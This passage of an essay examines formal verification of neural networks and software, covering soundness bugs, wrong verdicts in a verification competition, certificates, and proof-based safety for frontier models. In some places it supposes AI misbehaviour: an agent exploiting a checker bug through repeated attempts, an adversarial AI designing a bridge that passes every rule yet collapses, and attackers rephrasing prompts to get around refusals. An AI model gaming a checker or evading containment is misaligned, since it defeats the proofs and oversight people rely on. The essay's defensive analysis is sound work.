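Proof assistants can have soundness bugs, which make it possible to prove a false statement. AI-aided searches found some in 2026, and Sozeau and colleagues had reported in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, as Rocq was then called. Kleppmann also considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker, which is slightly too optimistic given these bugs.

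Most proofs that a kernel has accepted remain valid when a soundness bug is found, because they never use the faulty part. The risk is greater with AI, since an agent may make thousands of attempts and keep whatever the checker accepts. It could exploit a bug without intending to deceive. A second, independently written checker is a good defence, because the two are unlikely to have the same bug. Translating a proof into another system, as an agent did with the xv6 proof, provides a similar check if the theorem keeps its meaning.

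Dafny and Verus, which verify programs, normally accept a solver's answer without having a small kernel check each step. Such unchecked answers are still much more common for networks.

### Wrong verdicts about networks

Counterexamples are easy to check, but when a network verifier reports a proof, it usually provides no evidence that a separate program could check. So the competition's organisers usually discover a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

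Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 wrong results or missing counterexamples in 2026. The table shows where they occurred.

| Tool | Instances solved | Wrong or missing | Benchmarks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 | None |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 | None |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
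| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | Distribution shifts (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54), three others (4) |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | Image generators |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | Most of those it entered |

The total makes network verifiers look less reliable than they are. Agate, an early prototype, accounts for 84 percent of it, and its developer traced the problem to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The total also includes both false proofs and reports of a violation without a valid counterexample, though only false proofs create false confidence in a network.

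However, a false proof does not appear in the table if nobody finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and may report that the property holds when it finds none. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and deducted points only for the two contradicted results.

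Rounding can make even a counterexample disputable. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. The 2026 rules allow for small differences in the network's output, but a counterexample valid only with this allowance cannot count against another tool's proof. Otherwise, the organisers could penalise a tool for correctly proving that an output never exceeds 0 because another tool had found an output of −0.00005.

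SoundnessBench is a more direct test. It contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding, so a tool cannot safely report that a property holds just because an attack failed. Of the 60 instances, CORA proved 14 and left the rest unsettled, finding no counterexamples and making no errors. NeuralSAT also proved 14 and found 13 counterexamples, but gave eight wrong or unsupported answers.

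α,β-CROWN, whose own team proposed the benchmark, proved 14 instances and found 45 counterexamples. Its one remaining answer was wrong or unsupported and cost it 150 points, so Vibecheck came first with 53 correct answers and no errors. One bad answer in more than 3,000 is a very good record for the competition as a whole. But it shows that even the most successful verifier can fail, and a user who sees only the verdict has no way of knowing when.

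The results on the transformer benchmark remain unresolved for the same reason. The competition credited ACT with all 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 123, but the difference could come from a better method or from a bug that this benchmark cannot expose.

ACT's 200 results are weaker evidence than they appear because they come without a proof that others can check. Its other results also give reason for caution, since it proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 instances, compared with α,β-CROWN's 127, and ten of its answers elsewhere were wrong or unsupported. Its developers built in a test that compares the computed bounds with sampled runs of the network. This can expose a bound that excludes a real output, but it cannot show that every bound is correct.

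### Network proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier can make its answer checkable by recording a certificate, which is a list of the cases it considered and the calculation that settles each one. For the small network worked by hand at the start, the property y ≤ 0 needs only two cases:

```
h₂ off:  y = −h₁ − 1
         use 1 × (h₁ ≥ 0)
         result: y ≤ −1

h₂ on:   y = −h₁ + x₁ + x₂ − 2
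         use 1   × (h₁ ≥ −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)
             1.5 × (x₁ ≤ 1)
             0.5 × (x₂ ≤ 2)
         result: y ≤ −0.5
```

The verifier had to search for the right split and the multipliers 1, 1.5 and 0.5. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input, that each inequality is valid, that no multiplier is negative, and that the sums are right. It doesn't have to search, so it can be much smaller than the verifier.

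Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, there are multipliers that prove it. Once a verifier has fixed every unstable ReLU neuron as on or off, each case is a set of linear inequalities. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, even if they aren't the best ones, so the verifier can find them with fast, rounded arithmetic and the checker can repeat the final sums exactly. If rounding has made the bound too weak, the checker rejects the certificate instead of accepting a false proof.

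Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates of this kind to the verifier Marabou in 2022. They tested the method on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each, and it succeeded in almost all cases with little extra running time. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer later designed a format that different verifiers can use, together with a checker whose algorithm they proved correct. They tested it on 400 problems with 16 networks.

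Certificates are harder to use for the largest networks. A proof with a million cases needs a million calculations, and each one may depend on bounds for thousands of neurons in earlier layers, bounds that need certificates too. The first layer of VGGNet-16 has 3.2 million neurons, more than 10,000 times as many as a whole ACAS Xu network. For transformers, a checker would also have to confirm the verifier's bounds on the products and exponentials in attention.

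Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require certificates eventually. That would let the organisers settle the transformer results without waiting for someone to find a counterexample. It would also make AI-written verifiers such as Vibecheck easier to trust, since users would need to rely on the small checker instead of the code Claude wrote.

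## What does the comparison imply for frontier AI models?

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight AI model of late 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 20,300 times as many as VGGNet-16. Verifiers don't necessarily have to become more powerful by the same factor to make such models safe. The obstacle to verifying most properties that people want from a frontier model is that nobody can state them precisely. Some useful guarantees don't depend on the model's size, because they concern the software that limits what the model can do.

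### The gap in numbers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI lists its model at 2.8 trillion parameters on the download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report by 问舟 (2026), says the model ranks first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions with AI agents. The companies behind the strongest closed models generally don't publish parameter counts, so the size gap to those models is unknown.

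The factor of 20,300 compares total parameters, and other measures give smaller factors. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture of experts, so its layers contain many subnetworks and a router picks a few of them for each token. Only about 104 billion parameters are active at a time, about 750 times as many as VGGNet-16 has. In bytes, the factor is about 10,000, because Kimi K3.1 Pro uses two bytes per parameter, or 5.6 terabytes in total, while VGGNet-16 uses four.

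The choice of verified network matters far more, as the table shows.

| Verified network | Property | Parameters | Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, designed for its proof | Local robustness | 2.1 billion | 1,300 |
| VGGNet-16 | Local robustness | 138 million | 20,300 |
| BERT-tiny, after the embeddings | Local robustness | About 0.4 million | 7 million |
| ACAS Xu | Limits on advice over ranges of encounters | 13,300 | 210 million |
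| Drone controller | Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 10 billion |

### Why the factor misleads in both directions

Strict proofs for ordinary transformers have reached only a few million parameters, and something other than size must be limiting them. The slowest VGGNet-16 proofs took about 1,100 seconds on one machine. If verification time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a similar proof for Kimi K3.1 Pro would take 258 days on that machine, or about six hours if 1,000 machines could share the work. Any company that can train such a model could afford that.

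Depth is one obstacle, since bounds loosen with each layer. The model card *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers for the model that K3.1 Pro is based on. VGGNet-16 has 16 layers, and BERT-tiny has two.

The router also makes verification harder. If it scores two experts almost equally, a tiny change to the input can replace one subnetwork with another. The verifier then has to consider both, as it does for an unstable neuron. Unlike a ReLU neuron's output, which changes continuously as the neuron switches on, the layer's output can jump when the router changes its choice. All but one of Kimi K3's layers use experts, so a prompt of 100 tokens involves 9,200 routing decisions. If only 1 percent of them were uncertain between two options, there would be 2^92, or about 5 × 10^27, combinations.

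Even a proof of the same kind would establish very little about a frontier model. The VGGNet-16 result consists of 18 instances, each about small changes to one picture. The equivalent for a language model would be to prove, for 18 prompts, that the next token stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts. Covering a whole answer would also require a proof for each of its tokens. If each proof had a 99 percent chance of success, independently of the others, all the proofs for a 500-token answer would succeed only 0.7 percent of the time.

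The factor can also make a guarantee look much harder than it is. A language model gives every token a score, and a short program called a sampler then picks one. Developers can restrict the sampler to tokens that keep the output in a required format, such as valid JSON:

```python
def choose(scores, allowed):
    best = None
    for t in allowed:
        if best is None or scores[t] > scores[best]:
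            best = t
    return best
```

After the first pass through the loop, `best` is always one of the allowed tokens. This loop invariant proves that the function returns an allowed token whenever there is one. The theorem holds for every prompt and every set of weights, so the same proof covers a model with ten parameters and one with 2.8 trillion. But it guarantees only the form of the output, and valid JSON can contain a dangerous instruction.

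### Proofs about the world

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control an AI far more intelligent than people, because even such an AI cannot do what is provably impossible. They proposed hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that the program obeys certain safety rules. An AI could write both the program and the proof, and a small checker would accept or reject them, so nobody would have to trust the AI or analyse its weights.

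In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues described a more general approach that they call guaranteed safe AI. It requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, including any uncertainty about those effects. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. In their example of a DNA synthesis machine, the proof would have to show that the risk of harmful use of a sequence stays below a set limit.

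Sceptics reply that building the verifier is easier than modelling the world it has to reason about. To prove that a new virus is harmless, someone would have to model what it does inside a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has roughly 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly notes that biologists still can't identify about 40 percent of RNA. A model would also need data on the body's initial state. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, which researchers at Google completed in 2024, takes up 1.4 petabytes, and a whole brain is about a million times larger.

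Omohundro answers that a proof doesn't require a simulation. A weight of 1 kilogram on a spring shows why. If the spring has a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre and someone releases the weight half a metre from its resting point, the total energy is

```
E = ½mv² + ½kx² = 0 + ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 joules
```

Without friction, E never changes. Since ½mv² is never negative, ½kx² can't exceed 0.5, so the weight never moves more than half a metre from its resting point. Energy works like a loop invariant, and the proof covers all future times without calculating the weight's position at any of them. Critics answer that nobody knows of such a simple quantity for a large neural network. The proof also assumes that the equation includes every force on the weight, so it fails if someone pushes it.

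Bridges are a better example for Omohundro's argument. Engineers build safe ones without simulating every atom because they follow design rules and know when those rules apply. Omohundro suggests writing such rules in Lean and having AI systems prove that their designs follow them. But the existing rules were written for engineers who want the bridge to stand. An AI that wanted it to fall could search for a design that satisfies every rule and still collapses. Omohundro accepts that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and wants proofs that cover every action available to a defined class of adversaries. Branch and bound could eliminate those actions region by region, as it does for the inputs of a network, though someone would still have to define the class of adversaries correctly.

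It is also difficult to prove that a program won't harm other systems. A program can meet its specification exactly and still trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of ordinary requests. A proof that this can't happen would need an accurate description of every system the program might contact, and a list of everything the program must not damage is much longer than its specification.

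In the same debate, Omohundro described the goal of protecting software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI, instead of proving that an AI behaves well. This narrower goal is much more realistic because engineers build those systems and can design them for verification. Omohundro also hopes to protect social institutions from manipulation, but that would again require a model of how people behave.

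In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes that the law forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it forbids selling drugs without them. The comparison with drugs supports a weaker requirement than proof. A drug's safety bounds come from trials on a sample of patients, so by the same standard a statistical guarantee could be enough.

### What the AI-written proofs changed

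In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026. Sceptics accepted that AI would get better at proofs but doubted that it would soon supply the world models and specifications. So far, both predictions have held up. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. Unlike safety specifications, the theorem can be stated in one line and has a meaning that mathematicians agree on.

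Tolmach and Klaus wrote in September 2026 that the bottleneck had moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Kleppmann had expected this and regards it as progress, because writing a specification takes far less time than writing a proof by hand. This argument works well for a compression library but poorly for a DNA synthesiser, because we lack the biological knowledge that a specification would have to express.

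Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points to limits on what a formal language can express. TLA+ describes how a system changes over time. Its operators can state that something is true now, in the next state, in every later state or in at least one later state, but each statement concerns a single run of the system. Some safety properties compare runs, such as "the model refuses this request however the user words it" or "the output is the same whatever the secret is". People can sometimes check these by modelling two copies of the system at once, as TwoSafe does for global robustness, but this makes the proof larger.

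Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties proved instead. Anyone can easily check a bug report, but a proof about all inputs can lose its meaning if a single definition is wrong. For example, someone told only that Google had verified Signal would expect much more than was proved. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole of libsignal.

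### Narrow properties of a whole model

Researchers could try to extend the robustness proofs for small transformers to frontier models. BERT-tiny is the largest ordinary transformer with a strict result, while the results for the whole of GPT-2 rely partly on sampling. Such a proof for a frontier model would show that its answer stays the same when the numbers representing a prompt change very slightly.

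This would do little to prevent misuse. If a model refuses a request for instructions to make a nerve agent, the theorem would guarantee a refusal only for prompts whose embeddings are almost identical to that request's. An attacker could get outside the guarantee by rephrasing the request.

The proof would also soon be outdated. K3.1 Pro already differs from K3 because it was trained further and some of its attention layers were replaced. Many users run compressed versions of open models. According to 问舟's report, a version of K3.1 Pro with four bits per parameter takes up 1.4 terabytes, a quarter of the original size. Rounding the weights that coarsely produces a different network, which needs its own proof.

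A model designed for verification, as LipNeXt was, might avoid some of these problems. No one has shown that the approach works for language, where changing one small word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and should therefore change the answer.

Sampling works for a model of any size. But even if it puts the failure rate below one in a million, a service with 100 million similar requests a day could still have up to 100 failures daily. The estimate also covers only ordinary use, not attacks, and someone must first decide what counts as a failure.

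### Small networks and extracted programs

A small verified component can protect against a large unverified one. In the earlier example of a tank that overflows at 10 metres, a frontier model could propose how far to open the drain. A filter would accept the proposal only if the water would stay at or below 9 metres for the next minute, and would otherwise open the drain fully. If opening the drain fully always keeps the water at or below that level, the tank never overflows, whatever the model proposes.

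The networks that mark safe states in the 2026 competition have up to 4,000 parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 700 million times as large, but the proof does not involve its weights. Filters are therefore the most useful application of network verification to frontier models that current results support. They guarantee safety over a whole range of states for an unlimited time, but only where a few numbers describe the danger and the equations for the system are accurate.

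A filter for harmful text has no such description, so researchers could prove that it is robust but not that it recognises every harmful request.

Tegmark suggests removing the network from the final system. In the talk, he describes an automatic method that extracted the algorithm learned by a network trained to add numbers and translated it into Python code. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

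If people run the Python code instead of the network, the proof covers it directly, and any mistakes the network made don't matter. If they keep the network, they also need a proof that it agrees with the code on every input. Tegmark calls the result a toy example and planned to test the method on a wider range of algorithms. Addition has an exact specification, so success with addition is weak evidence that the method would work for the parts of a language model that judge whether a request is dangerous.

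### The software around the model

The strongest existing proofs are about conventional software, and they can guarantee limits on what an AI model does without describing how the model works. Suppose an AI agent may read the files in a project but change only those in an output folder, and a small program checks every request against these permissions. The theorem to prove is that no sequence of requests can change a file outside the output folder. The theorem covers every sequence a model could send, including deliberate attempts to get around the check, so the model's parameter count doesn't matter.

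Verified software of the necessary size already exists. An AI agent could run in a virtual machine on seL4, like the one the attackers in the helicopter test failed to break out of. Engineers could also verify the encryption that protects a model's weights from theft. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes this kind of verification for Signal.

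Such proofs have become more urgent because AI is now very good at finding bugs. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. An attacker needs only one bug that the defenders missed. Galois therefore recommends proofs for critical parts such as memory isolation and access control, including those in AI infrastructure. The company sells verification services, but its argument is sound, because fixing bugs one at a time cannot show that none remain.

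The software that runs frontier models is far larger than anything with a proof of functional correctness. Moonshot AI suggests running Kimi K3.1 Pro with general-purpose libraries such as vLLM, which depend on graphics drivers and usually on Linux. Engineers could put all of this inside an isolated virtual machine and verify only the layer beneath it. Graphics cards make that harder because they can read and write memory directly. When Chong and colleagues described the proofs for Amazon's isolation engine, the proofs did not yet cover PCI devices such as graphics cards.

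*Formal Verification is Overrated* favours using AI to build verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for AI safety research. It argues that developers who built only verified tools would lose out to competitors who built generally capable AI. Isolating a general model in a virtual machine avoids that problem because people can still use the model. However, the model is useful only if it can affect something outside the virtual machine, and each permitted action is a possible way to cause harm. For example, a verified program can ensure that an agent emails only approved addresses, but it can't ensure that what the agent writes is true.
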